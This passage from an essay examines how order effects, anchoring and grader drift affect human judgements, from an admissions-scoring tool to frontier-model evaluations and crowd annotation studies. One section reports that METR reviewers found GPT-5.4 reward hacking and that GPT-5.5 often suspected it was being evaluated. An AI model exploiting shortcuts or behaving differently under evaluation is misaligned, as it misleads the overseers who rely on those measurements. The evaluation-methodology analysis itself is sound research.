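Liu and colleagues had only the application files, with no reliable record of which scores were right to serve as a reference judgement. They also did not measure an order effect. They do not mention giving participants different orders, and one of their charts uses the application number as the position in the sequence, so everyone apparently saw the files in the same order. If so, nobody can tell whether the tenth applicant got a low score because the application was weak or because it came tenth.

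### Revisions, agreement and self-ratings

In phase one, BiasEye users changed their scores more often than the comparison group did, both overall and in the sections on education and honours. In phase two, they made fewer changes overall and in the sections on competitions and other activities. The researchers interpret the first result as a sign that BiasEye users were more aware of inconsistency, and the second as a sign that they had already corrected most of their inconsistent scores. On this interpretation, both more and fewer revisions count in BiasEye's favour. Without a reference judgement, we cannot tell whether a revision improved or worsened a score.

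The significance tests for revisions also seem to compare applications rather than people. The Mann-Whitney test compares each member of one group with each member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher value. With nine people per group, that count cannot exceed 81, yet the reported counts for revisions range from 389 to 1,181. Those numbers make sense if the researchers compared average revisions for the 40 applications, which gives up to 1,600 comparisons. Such a test cannot show whether most BiasEye users revised more often or whether one or two very active people raised the average.

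Both groups revised early applications more often than later ones. Liu and colleagues think this is because participants' criteria became more stable. But participants also had more time to reconsider early applications, and they may have revised less as they got tired.

Scores for strong applicants were more concentrated in the BiasEye group. The researchers measured concentration with kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far away, but they do not report a significance test for the difference. They compared only applicants who appeared in both groups' results at the relevant score level, which excludes some applicants on whom the groups disagreed. The concentration could also come from the panel itself, because people who all see the same school rankings will tend to give similar scores, whether or not rankings predict talent. An order effect shared by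 reviewers who read the files in the same order would also increase agreement.

The clearest differences are in participants' self-reports, and the tests of these do use the 18 people. If we pick one person at random from each group, the BiasEye user has about a 90% chance of reporting more consistent criteria, counting ties as half, and about a 96% chance of reporting greater satisfaction. BiasEye users also felt they worked more efficiently and could distinguish better between applicants. After phase two, both groups rated their criteria as more consistent than before. This is evidence of confidence, which the paper's summary lists among BiasEye's benefits, but a display that makes scores look orderly could raise confidence without making the scores fairer.

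The paper contradicts itself on workload. Its introduction states that the additional design elements increased cognitive load. But its results section reports that BiasEye users felt less mental and time pressure in phase one, and that mental and physical workload fell in both groups in phase two. The questionnaire data support the results section, though both groups found the system harder to learn once it included the summary page.

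### Following a prediction without understanding it

Of the 19 participants whose screen recordings the researchers analysed, 17 revised scores on the model's recommendation. Sometimes the prediction led them to notice something they had missed, such as an applicant's mathematics competition. Others rejected predictions for good reasons. One noticed that an applicant's low class rank came from being in a selective class, which the model did not take into account.

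Another participant had given an applicant a 1 where the model predicted about 5. He said he didn't quite understand the prediction but decided to "increase the score a bit", although the researchers had told everyone at the start that the model could be wrong. He may have reasoned that such a large gap must mean something, which would be sensible if the model were usually right. The prediction may also have acted as an anchor, since it was a suggested score for the applicant under review.

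Participants paid little attention to scores that matched the model's predictions. None of them looked for applicants on whom they and the model agreed, and one said there was "no issue at all" with those. This is risky when the model has learned the reviewer's distortions, because the distorted scores will then match the predictions. The flags will instead draw attention to scores that depart from the reviewer's usual pattern.

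Liu and colleagues recognise that participants relied heavily on the predictions. They suggest that future systems warn reviewers about the model's limits and ask them how confident they are in their own judgement. They also propose letting reviewers choose the attributes and lock the scores of unusual applicants.

### Earlier tools and a better control group

Much of BiasEye's account of admissions builds on *Making a Pecan Pie* (Talkad Sukumar, Metoyer and He, 2018). The researchers interviewed four admissions officers at a selective American university, watched each one review a sample application, and observed a mock committee meeting for about two hours. Officers there each read 1,000 to 2,000 applications in about four months. Most assessed academic performance before letters, activities and essays, so a strong academic record could create a halo effect. The researchers suggested letting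 reviewers read the parts of an application in different orders.

They inferred such biases by comparing the officers' tasks with descriptions in the psychological literature, and did not measure any. They also proposed displays that they had not built or tested, and warned that a display that reduces one bias could introduce another. The committee they described discussed applicants school by school, from a list sorted by grades within each school. This suggests a further risk, because it puts similar applicants next to each other, and contrast in the German interviews was strongest between similar candidates.

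Podium's evaluation was also small and informal. Wall and colleagues asked four experts in information visualisation to rank films with it. One discovered that she preferred newer films. Another doubted the model's accuracy, and a third described "having an argument with the model" when it kept moving a film back to the top. Wall and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply use the tool to confirm their existing biases. But Podium is meant to help people explore their preferences, so a model that reproduces a bias can still be useful. BiasEye, by contrast, uses the same kind of model as the standard for deciding which scores look wrong.

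*Left, Right, and Gender* (Wall, Narechania and colleagues, 2021) provides a stronger test, in which people saw their own interaction history. Fifty online workers each chose 10 of 180 fictitious politicians for a committee to review public opinion on an abortion law, and also picked 10 films to represent a larger collection. In some versions, the software coloured the items a participant had already looked at, and a side panel compared their attention with the whole dataset. If the dataset was 32% women but half of a participant's clicks were on women, the panel showed the difference. Some participants saw a similar summary between making their first choices and revising them.

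Everyone could revise their choices, including a control group that had seen no display. The researchers could therefore compare second looks with and without the display, which Liu and colleagues could not do for the preference model. In the political task, people who saw the summary before revising made more changes, but their final committees were no closer to the make-up of the dataset. Those who had seen any of the displays tended to choose committees more lopsided by party. In the film task, the summary did not increase revisions.

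More revisions therefore do not necessarily mean less bias, which weakens the main behavioural evidence for BiasEye. Wall, Narechania and colleagues call their results on bias inconclusive, and speculate that people who become aware of an unconscious bias may pursue their conscious preferences more strongly. Some participants deliberately chose mostly women because the law concerned abortion, so their departure from a proportional committee was not an error. The experiment had 11 to 14 people in each of four groups, so it could also have missed a modest benefit.

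In an earlier laboratory trial, the same display helped one participant correct a slip. She had chosen ten Democrats, but when she saw the panel she realised that she had forgotten to remove a filter. She then changed her committee to six Democrats and four Republicans. As with the overlooked mathematics competition, she recognised the slip as soon as she saw it. Displays of this kind may be better at revealing slips than at changing how people weigh the evidence.

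The same researchers argue that a false alarm about bias is relatively harmless, apart from possibly hurting the user's ego. That may be true of a chart of past clicks, but a predicted score, unlike the chart, recommends an answer. The participant who raised a score of 1 without knowing why may have been responding to a false alarm.

### Later tests and repeat judgements

Controlled tests of such tools are still uncommon. *Complex Cognition* (2026), a review of software that combines several interactive charts for complex analysis, finds that researchers mostly evaluate this software through case studies and interviews. It argues that only user experiments can reliably show that a system improves people's analysis, but that they are hard to design when a tool has many interacting parts. BiasEye is such a tool, with a summary page that combines a table, a chart, a timer and a model.

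*CommSense* (2026) is a more recent experiment with a clearer comparison. It randomly assigned 24 people who regularly read hotel reviews to either an interface meant to reduce bias from the way comments are presented or an ordinary comment section. The ordinary version had a similar-looking comment panel, with simple filters, a chart of positive and negative comments, and a notepad. This made it a realistic alternative to the new interface, but the study concerns impressions of hotels rather than a long series of scores, and 12 people per group are enough to detect only large effects.

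Larger studies with professionals are feasible. *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review?* studies 311 admissions officers using survey answers, focus groups and simulated admissions decisions, though it does not test an interface. It found three distinct definitions of holistic review among them, centred on the whole file, the whole person or the whole context. Two officers may therefore score the same applicant differently because they understand the task differently, which is one reason to compare reviewers with themselves as well as with each other.

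BiasEye's designers could have tested reviewers' consistency by showing some files twice, at different places in the sequence. A reviewer who gives the same file a 2 and later a 4 has been inconsistent, whatever the right score is. Researchers who collect ratings of AI models' answers already use such checks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only strong ones to test their models.

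Repeat judgements also avoid the need for an expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds in a mathematical analysis that checking raters against themselves works better than checking them against experts under a wide range of conditions, especially when preferences are almost evenly divided. This assumes that a careful rater will usually give the same answer again, but a rater with a consistent bias would also pass the check.

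The assumption may fail when people have no settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which the same person gave different scores to identical content. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral AI answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed while answering. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures do not show how common the problem is. But if many of a reviewer's scores are of this kind, a preference model can learn little from them, and a mismatch between score and prediction may be due to chance rather than bias.

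## What evaluation documents say about human judgement

Automated graders now score much of what frontier models produce, but people still judge a good deal of it. Professionals compare a model's work with a human colleague's, and physicians write and apply the criteria for good medical answers. In uplift studies, assessors decide whether participants have completed their tasks. Reviewers read transcripts to find out how a model got its score, and outside organisations examine developers' conclusions about risk. Documents from 2025 and 2026 describe how these people are meant to work, but usually give more detail about who they are than about the order in which they see the material.

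### Comparing finished work

GDPval is an OpenAI test of how well AI models do professional work, such as preparing spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering designs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports human grades for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A grader from the relevant occupation receives the original request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the pieces and explains the ranking. One comparison takes over an hour on average. The researchers sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample, which gives nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model.

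The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the work unchanged. They concede that graders may still have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognises a model may form an opinion of the work before reading it in full.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not mention the order in which graders saw the pieces of work, whether graders saw earlier scores or an AI grade, or any step for settling disagreements. They may have randomised the order without reporting it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which used an AI judge on GDPval tasks, reports balancing the positions of the two candidates.

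The estimate of average review time uses only each expert's first attempt at a task, so some experts apparently graded the same task more than once. By the second attempt, an expert has already seen other answers to the same request. The contrast effect in the German interviews was strongest between similar candidates, so it could plausibly arise here too, but the paper reports no test for it.

Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. For each comparison, a grader's score H is 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is

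agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

averaged over all pairs of graders. This figure depends partly on how often the model wins. Suppose two graders ignore the work and choose the model's version at random 12.5% of the time, which was GPT-4o's win rate. Without ties, they would agree in 0.125² + 0.875² ≈ 78% of cases. For a model that wins half the time, the same carelessness would produce only 50% agreement. High agreement about a weak model is therefore poor evidence of careful grading.

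In a follow-up, other experts rated how bad GPT-5's work was in cases where it had lost to the human. They could call it catastrophic, bad, or acceptable but subpar, or they could disagree with the original grader and call the model's work better. These options revealed the first verdict. The experts did not always follow it, since 23% of the ratings still favoured the model, but it may have anchored some of them. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group to judge the same work without knowing which side had lost.

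### Physicians as authors, graders and reviewers

OpenAI's HealthBench tests use realistic health conversations and rubrics, which list the criteria a good answer should meet. Physicians write these rubrics, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says that HealthBench Professional, a newer version about clinicians' work, uses "multi-stage physician adjudication" (quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*). That phrase does not specify how many physicians consider each conversation or whether the later ones know the earlier verdicts.

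A rubric replaces one overall score with many small decisions about whether an answer meets a criterion. This leaves less room for calibration drift than a ten-point scale, but a grader can still become more or less strict about what meets a criterion. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, illustrates the workload. Two separate groups of physicians marked the same answers from 11 models, and each group made 7,500 decisions per model. In the second group, 31 physicians shared the answers from DeepSeek V3.2, averaging about 240 decisions each, while only four shared those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaging almost 1,900 each.

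The two groups agreed fairly well, with an average of 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes lower agreement on some models to plausible answers that left important points implicit. The number of graders may also have contributed, since the four models with the highest agreement each had at least 21 physicians in the second group, while the other seven had between 4 and 12. When few people grade a model, one unusually strict grader has more influence, and that strictness can look like a weakness of the model.

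OpenAI also had physicians write their own answers to health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers, covering 3,500 responses, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. OpenAI does not state whether the panel knew which answers came from a model, what order it read them in, or how many physicians judged each one. The announcement is a short product post, so these omissions reveal little about the procedure. According to the post, more than 260 physicians have reviewed over 700,000 model responses for the company, so the series one physician reads can be long. If 260 people had shared the responses equally, each would have reviewed about 2,700.

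Another medical evaluation, *AI Consilium* (2026), tests second opinions that combine several specialties and describes more safeguards. Six physicians rated outputs in random order, without seeing model names or the paired answer for the same case from the other experimental condition. Random order does not remove halo effects, though. With 27 rating fields per form, a physician who liked the clinical reasoning might then rate the final report too generously.

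Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, had four clinicians rate AI-written health summaries for 31 people on five criteria. Each person's summary had three versions, generated from different combinations of data. The total of 1,860 ratings equals 31 × 3 × 5 × 4, so every clinician apparently rated every version. If they read a person's three versions side by side, a mediocre summary could look worse beside an excellent one. But each version would then always appear with the same two others, so contrast would mostly exaggerate real differences rather than favour a version because it happened to appear beside weaker ones.

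For *ClinEdge* (2026), a test based on real patients' cases, an orthopaedic surgeon graded the models' answers and wrote a note explaining every failing grade. A panel of 19 physicians then checked the grades against the saved conversations and settled disagreements by discussion and majority view. The panel could catch the surgeon's mistakes, but its members started from the surgeon's grade, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

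In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), a clinician and three AI graders each mark every criterion as true or false. If at least two AI graders disagree with the clinician, the criterion goes back to the clinician, whose answer is final. With only two possible answers, a clinician who knows why a criterion has come back also knows what most of the AI graders chose. If the clinician and at least two AI graders make the same mistake, the criterion does not go back. The AI graders are also the three models under test, so each one affects which grades of its own answers the clinician reviews again.

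### Assessing uplift studies

In an uplift study, assessors judge what people achieved rather than what a model wrote. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models as well as the internet. Assessors judged each task blind, against a fixed criterion. In the cell culture task, for example, participants had to grow human cells through three consecutive transfers with more than 85% of the cells alive.

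A contrast effect is unlikely with a criterion of this kind, because the share of living cells does not depend on how the previous participant did. Blinding still mattered, because only four participants with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks. If assessors had wrongly passed one person in the first group and wrongly failed one in the second, the group with AI would have come out ahead, although the difference would still have been far too small to rule out chance.

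For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in fields including biosecurity and cybersecurity. Participants in these studies usually know whether they are using AI, so their expectations can affect how well they do. As a partial remedy, interviewees suggested not telling the people who assess outcomes or analyse the data which group each participant was in. This should be easier with cell cultures than with written plans, where AI phrasing could reveal who had help.

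Interviewees also complained about poor documentation. One said the reports developers publish with their models often do not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews, because of commercial or security concerns. When reports leave out such basic facts, the lack of any mention of grading order is weak evidence about how assessors worked.

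### Reading transcripts and reviewing risk assessments

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of how much transcript reviewers can change a result. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

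Some shortcuts are obvious cheating, but reviewers need judgement to classify others. A contrast effect could lead a reviewer who has just read several blatant cases to let a milder one pass. The playbook also describes a review by Apollo Research, another evaluator. In 52% of samples from one test, the review found moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 suspected it was being evaluated. The standard for "moderate" could drift between samples. OpenAI does not state whether people or an AI model assigned these levels.

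Outside reviewers also examine a developer's overall case that its models are safe enough. METR publishes reviews of AI developers' risk assessments alongside its own evaluations of their models. It accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to models and free usage. Refusing payment removes one reason to favour the developer, but it does not prevent anchoring. A reviewer who begins with the developer's report sees the developer's conclusion before forming their own.

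### What the guidance asks for

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 playbook for outside organisations that test its models and for readers of their reports. It recommends that reports state what claim the evaluation supports and describe the tasks, the exact system under test, the budget, and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It also recommends explaining how evaluators checked for problems such as reward hacking, refusals and faulty tasks. When reviewers disqualify some of a model's successes, OpenAI wants readers to see which ones, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. Such a report would show the reviewers' decisions but not the order in which they made them. The playbook does not mention order effects, anchoring, blinding or grader drift.

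The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The document covers only automated evaluations. It explicitly excludes expert assessment of capabilities and uplift studies, for which it refers readers to guidance from the research organisation RAND. Its grading recommendations include using the same criteria and graders for every model and checking the grader for bias and calibration, but they do not mention order effects, anchoring, blinding or drift over a series of items.

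Under this guidance, evaluators are still to check automated scores against human judgements of a representative sample, but the network does not explain how to collect those judgements. If a person marked 200 answers in one sitting and became more lenient along the way, an automated grader with a constant standard would seem too strict on the later answers. An evaluator who adjusted the grader to match the person's marks would build that drift into the automated scores.

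Paskov and colleagues discuss blinding, but the main text of their study does not mention order effects, anchoring or grader drift. Their interviewees worried about other changes over time, such as developers updating a model in the middle of a study or the public becoming better at using AI. The interviews were open-ended, so interviewees may have left out grader drift only because other problems seemed more pressing.

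### Many grades or one decision

The playbook's glossary defines an evaluation as a particular test and an assessment as a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a conclusion. Graders in an evaluation make many similar decisions in a row, while an assessment may end in a single decision about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, such as giving novices meaningful help with dangerous biology.

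When people grade many outputs, random order can keep order effects from distorting a model's average. Suppose the previous answer shifts each score by 0.3 points, up or down with equal probability. Over 200 scores, the typical error in the average is 0.3 / √200 ≈ 0.02 points. But if every grader reads model A's answer before model B's, and this always lowers B's score by 0.3, B's average will be 0.3 too low however many answers they read.

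A threshold decision has no long series of scores over which such errors could cancel out. The previous comparable decision may have been months earlier and about another model, so order is more likely to matter through the sequence of the evidence and who gives an opinion first. The biology trial shows how much the starting point can differ within one study. A panel might feel reassured if it first read that 5.2% of participants with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Another might feel alarmed if it started with the pooled analysis, in which Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval for that estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with both a reduction and a large increase.

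Shuffling the evidence would not remove order effects for a panel that reads it together, because every member would still see it in the same order. The members could instead read the evidence in different orders and write down their conclusions before they talk. None of the three guidance documents proposes this.

Graders' judgement also affects the panel's. If graders are consistently too lenient, the panel receives a score that is too high, and near a threshold a small error can change the decision. The panel cannot correct the error through careful discussion unless it knows how the graders worked.

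### From written procedures to actual grading

A written procedure shows what the organisers asked graders to do, but not what the graders did. GDPval's organisers removed the labels but still could not be sure that the comparisons were blind. The German study grant programme told its interviewers about contrast effects and how to avoid them, with no detectable improvement. A team may also take a precaution without thinking to report it, such as shuffling the outputs by default.

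To learn what graders actually do, researchers need to know who saw which item and when. Some of this information probably exists already. GDPval's software recorded how long graders took and whether they had graded a task before, and *ClinEdge* kept a log of every grade and note from its 224 evaluations. If such records include the order in which graders saw the outputs, researchers could check whether graders scored similar outputs differently after a strong answer than after a weak one.

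## Experiments on people who rate model outputs

Records of this kind already exist for annotators, the people who label text or speech and rate chatbot replies so that developers can train and test AI models. Most are online workers paid small sums for short tasks. Like graders of frontier models, they judge items one after another on a common scale, and several research groups have checked their ratings for anchoring and order effects.

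### A standard reply worth 100 points

*Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020) reports the closest early test of anchoring. Earlier research had found that raters agree more when they compare each reply with a standard reply that has a fixed value, and the study tested whether anchoring caused that agreement. In it, 77 online workers read 50 short Reddit conversations and rated three chatbots' replies to each for readability and coherence, using any number they liked.

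About half of the workers saw the reply from the original conversation as a standard, with a value of 100 for both qualities. The others saw neither the reply nor the value. Within each group, some workers gave both ratings on one screen and others gave them on separate screens. The table shows average ratings and the consistency between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | No anchor | Anchor |
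|---|---|---|
| Average rating, one screen | 59 | 73 |
| Average rating, separate screens | 61 | 69 |
| Consistency on readability, one screen | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Consistency on coherence, one screen | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Consistency on readability, separate screens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Consistency on coherence, separate screens | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Ratings moved 14 points towards 100 in one format and 8 in the other, and consistency rose in three of the four comparisons. If the workers thought the original replies were better than the chatbots', a contrast effect would have lowered the ratings, so the anchoring effect must have been stronger.

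However, part of this shift may not be a bias. On a scale without limits, a 59 has no fixed meaning. Two workers with the same opinion of the replies may use different ranges, one from 1 to 10 and the other from 1 to 100. A standard reply gives them a common unit, which should make their numbers more alike even if their judgements don't change.

The results by working time support the same conclusion. Among workers who took less than the average of 57 minutes, the anchor raised ratings by only about 2 points in either format. Among slower workers, it raised them from 40 to 72 on one screen and from 59 to 83 on separate screens. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. In the only set that reproduces its overall averages, just 27 workers were slow, 11 of them without an anchor, so a few people who gave low ratings could account for much of the difference. The anchor also made people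 take longer, so the slow groups may have differed in other ways.

Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the number or the text of the standard reply caused the effect. They also combined each worker's ratings over the whole task, so their results do not show whether the anchor changed which chatbot workers rated highest, the question that would matter most to an evaluator comparing models.

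The chatbots were small neural networks that the researchers had trained from scratch on Reddit conversations. They were far weaker than today's models, and networks of this type tended to give dull, generic replies. Messages in the training data averaged about 14 words, and workers spent roughly 11 seconds on each rating. Someone who reads a long medical answer has much more information, besides the anchor, on which to base a rating.

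### The influence of the previous item

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for order effects in existing datasets. They fitted the equation

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂G + error

where Yₜ is a worker's answer to the current item, Yₜ₋₁ is the same worker's previous answer, and G is the reference judgement, either an expert's answer or the average of at least 15 workers. If workers judge each item independently, β₁ should be zero.

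Workers did two tasks, each with two possible answers. In the first, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the second, which of two events had happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.17 for the first task and −0.57 for the second, so they tended to switch answers from one question to the next. If a worker had a 50% chance of choosing an answer after giving the opposite one, the chance of repeating that answer would be about 46% in the first task and 36% in the second.

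Either a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy would produce this pattern, and Mathur and colleagues do not choose between them. The fallacy seems more plausible when workers judge the order of events. One pair of events is not better or worse than the next, so there is little to contrast, but a worker may well feel that "the second event came first" is due after several opposite answers.

The third task showed a slight assimilation effect. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well a machine translation kept the meaning of a human one. Among reliable workers, a score one standard deviation higher was followed by a next score 0.03 standard deviations higher (β₁ = 0.03). Among workers whose ratings had failed quality checks, β₁ was 0.19. The reliable workers' effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last. The opposite effect, contrast between candidates,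 also faded over the sequence in the German interviews.

Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, on average, after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. This overstates the order effect, since a β₁ of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07 if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The rest may reflect real differences in quality, because the 0.18 figure does not control for the current translation's quality.

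Averaging more workers' scores reduced the gap, but it was still 0.12 with 15 workers per translation because everyone who worked on a batch saw the same order. The order of the translation systems was random, so the bias should largely cancel out in a system's average over many sentences. But it remains in the scores of individual sentences, which researchers use to study errors and to train automatic metrics. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order.

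The answer format may explain why the direction differs. A slider lets a worker start from the last score and adjust, but a choice between two options does not. This would fit Röseler and colleagues' finding that anchoring was strong when people typed a number and undetectable when they chose between two options. But three tasks are too few to establish a rule, and a fourth, in which workers rated the emotions in news headlines, showed no clear effect among the better workers.

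Assimilation also appears in website ratings. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) reports that people tended to give a low rating after a poor item and a high rating after a good one. But website users mostly choose what to rate and when, so someone who rates several favourite films in one evening would produce the same pattern even without assimilation.

### Early and late in a batch

Other experiments measured the effect of an item's place in the batch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed the work of 908 people who each labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Annotators were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive.

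This decline could be calibration drift, if people got used to coarse language and raised their threshold, but it is neither contrast nor assimilation. Beck and colleagues think tiredness or boredom may be the main cause. They could not test these explanations, because everyone who labelled a given tweet saw it at the same place in its batch.

The fixed order also makes the decline less certain than it looks. The published standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent, but the labels cover only 3,000 tweets, with about 15 labels each. If the labels for each tweet correlate at 0.4, for example, the standard errors should be about 2.6 times as large. The decline for offensive language would then be barely statistically significant, and the decline for hate speech could be due to chance.

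The order of the questions about a single tweet can matter more than the order of the tweets. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Beck and others on the same team. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when they had already answered the question about offensive language. Some annotators may have felt that labelling a tweet offensive was enough, which would be a form of contrast between the two criteria, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm this. Graders who apply a long rubric also answer many questions about each item, and shuffling the items would not remove this effect.

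An annotator may also miss a category that has not come up for a while. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, asked online workers to sort tweets about hurricanes into categories. One category, reports about people affected by the disaster, appeared twice near the start of the list and then not again until the end, more than a dozen tweets later. The workers' error rate was 32% on the first example, 18% on the second and 48% on the last.

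The researchers attribute this to fading memory of the category. But the last example came at the end of the list, when workers may have been tired. Only 44 responses remained after the researchers excluded people who had taken part more than once. In a second list with evenly spaced examples, the error rate showed no clear trend. If the effect is real, it matters for reviewers who search transcripts for rare behaviour such as reward hacking, because they may read many clean transcripts before they reach a bad one.

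### Choosing the first items

If the first few items set a reviewer's standard, an organiser could choose those items carefully and discard their scores. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) tested this idea in 17 experiments with 1,640 annotators. The annotators rated how positive product reviews were, from 1 to 5, and could not go back to earlier ones. In some experiments the list opened with the two most negative reviews, and in others with the three most positive.

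The reference judgement was the average rating from a separate group who saw the reviews in random orders. The researchers then measured each annotator's mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = (|x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n

where x is the annotator's rating of a review and y is the reference judgement. They conclude that extreme opening reviews bias the ratings that follow. The measure ignores the direction of an error, however. If a review deserves a 3, a rating of 2 and a rating of 4 count the same, so the error cannot show whether a negative opening lowered later ratings through assimilation or raised them through contrast.

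To find a better set of opening reviews, Toker and colleagues trained statistical models to predict an annotator's later error from the first three reviews. The models used features such as a review's length and how far its reference rating was from 1, from 5 and from the nearest whole number. Annotators who started with three reviews chosen using the resulting guidelines made substantially smaller errors than those who started with three random reviews or none, and the guidelines also worked for hotel reviews. A panel could copy this method without knowing which mechanism is at work, but it would need practice items with trusted scores, which are hard to get for difficult model outputs.

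### When the order carries information

A random order can also take away context that raters need. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) collected 2,574 short clips of people talking about their lives. Some crowdworkers rated the emotion in clips from different speakers in random order, while others rated the clips of one monologue in their original sequence.

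Workers agreed slightly more with one another when the order was random, but those who heard the monologue in sequence came closer to the speakers' ratings of their own emotions. For speakers recorded outside the exam period, the average distance between the workers' and speakers' ratings on the scale from calm to excited was 1.67 with the original sequence and 1.82 with random order. If the speakers are the best judges of how they felt, the random-order ratings were less accurate despite the higher agreement.

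A reviewer needs to read the steps in an AI agent's transcript in sequence, as with a monologue. A command that deletes a file may look reckless by itself but sensible after the user's request to clear the folder. An organiser can shuffle whole transcripts to spread order effects, but not the steps within each one.

### The same annotator at different times

In two recent studies, people judged some of the items again. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again.

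In an interview afterwards, one annotator described a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt they might have started to look for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective. The feeling that an objective text was due could have had the same result. The researchers did not test this recollection against the recorded scores.

The second ratings show how much a person's scores can change. One annotator's first and second scores had a correlation of 0.58, and the other's had a correlation of 0.42. The two annotators agreed more in the second round, when the correlation between their scores was 0.68. But the researchers had chosen 220 of the 250 texts because the first ratings disagreed strongly. Choosing texts this way picks out unusual scores, so agreement would probably have improved even if the annotators had learned nothing.

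*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude et al., 2026) used hidden repeats to look for drift. Two experienced language-technology researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers were annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 items from early in the sequence reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items and the other to 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and neither annotator showed a clear trend.

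This is evidence against a large drift within a batch, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Each annotator found fewer than one use in ten annoying, so the repeats can have included only a few annoying uses. The repeats also could not show a change between batches, because each item was repeated within its own batch. One annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labelled on a different day. That annotator's rate was flat within each batch.

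The other annotator's rate was stable across the two batches but rose later, in a separate set that included papers written by GPT models. In that set, the annotator found 17.9% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying, compared with 11.5% earlier. The items were different, so chance may explain some of the increase, but the annotator also reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. A panel that works over several days would therefore need to repeat items across days.

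### The first or the second answer

People choosing the better of two answers could favour the one on the left or the one they read first. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, in a dataset of paired answers with 27,734 entries, people preferred the second answer almost exactly half of the time when positions were random.

An unbiased group of voters would produce that result, but it is good evidence that they were unbiased only if they saw the answers in those random positions. If researchers shuffle the answers after the vote, about half of the preferred ones will come second however biased the voters were. An average of 50% could also hide opposite biases in different people. Researchers could test for bias directly by showing the same pair to some voters in one order and to others in the reverse order, then comparing their choices. Even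 if voters were biased, random positions would keep the bias from favouring one model on average, as a random order does with scores.

### How the tasks differ from frontier grading

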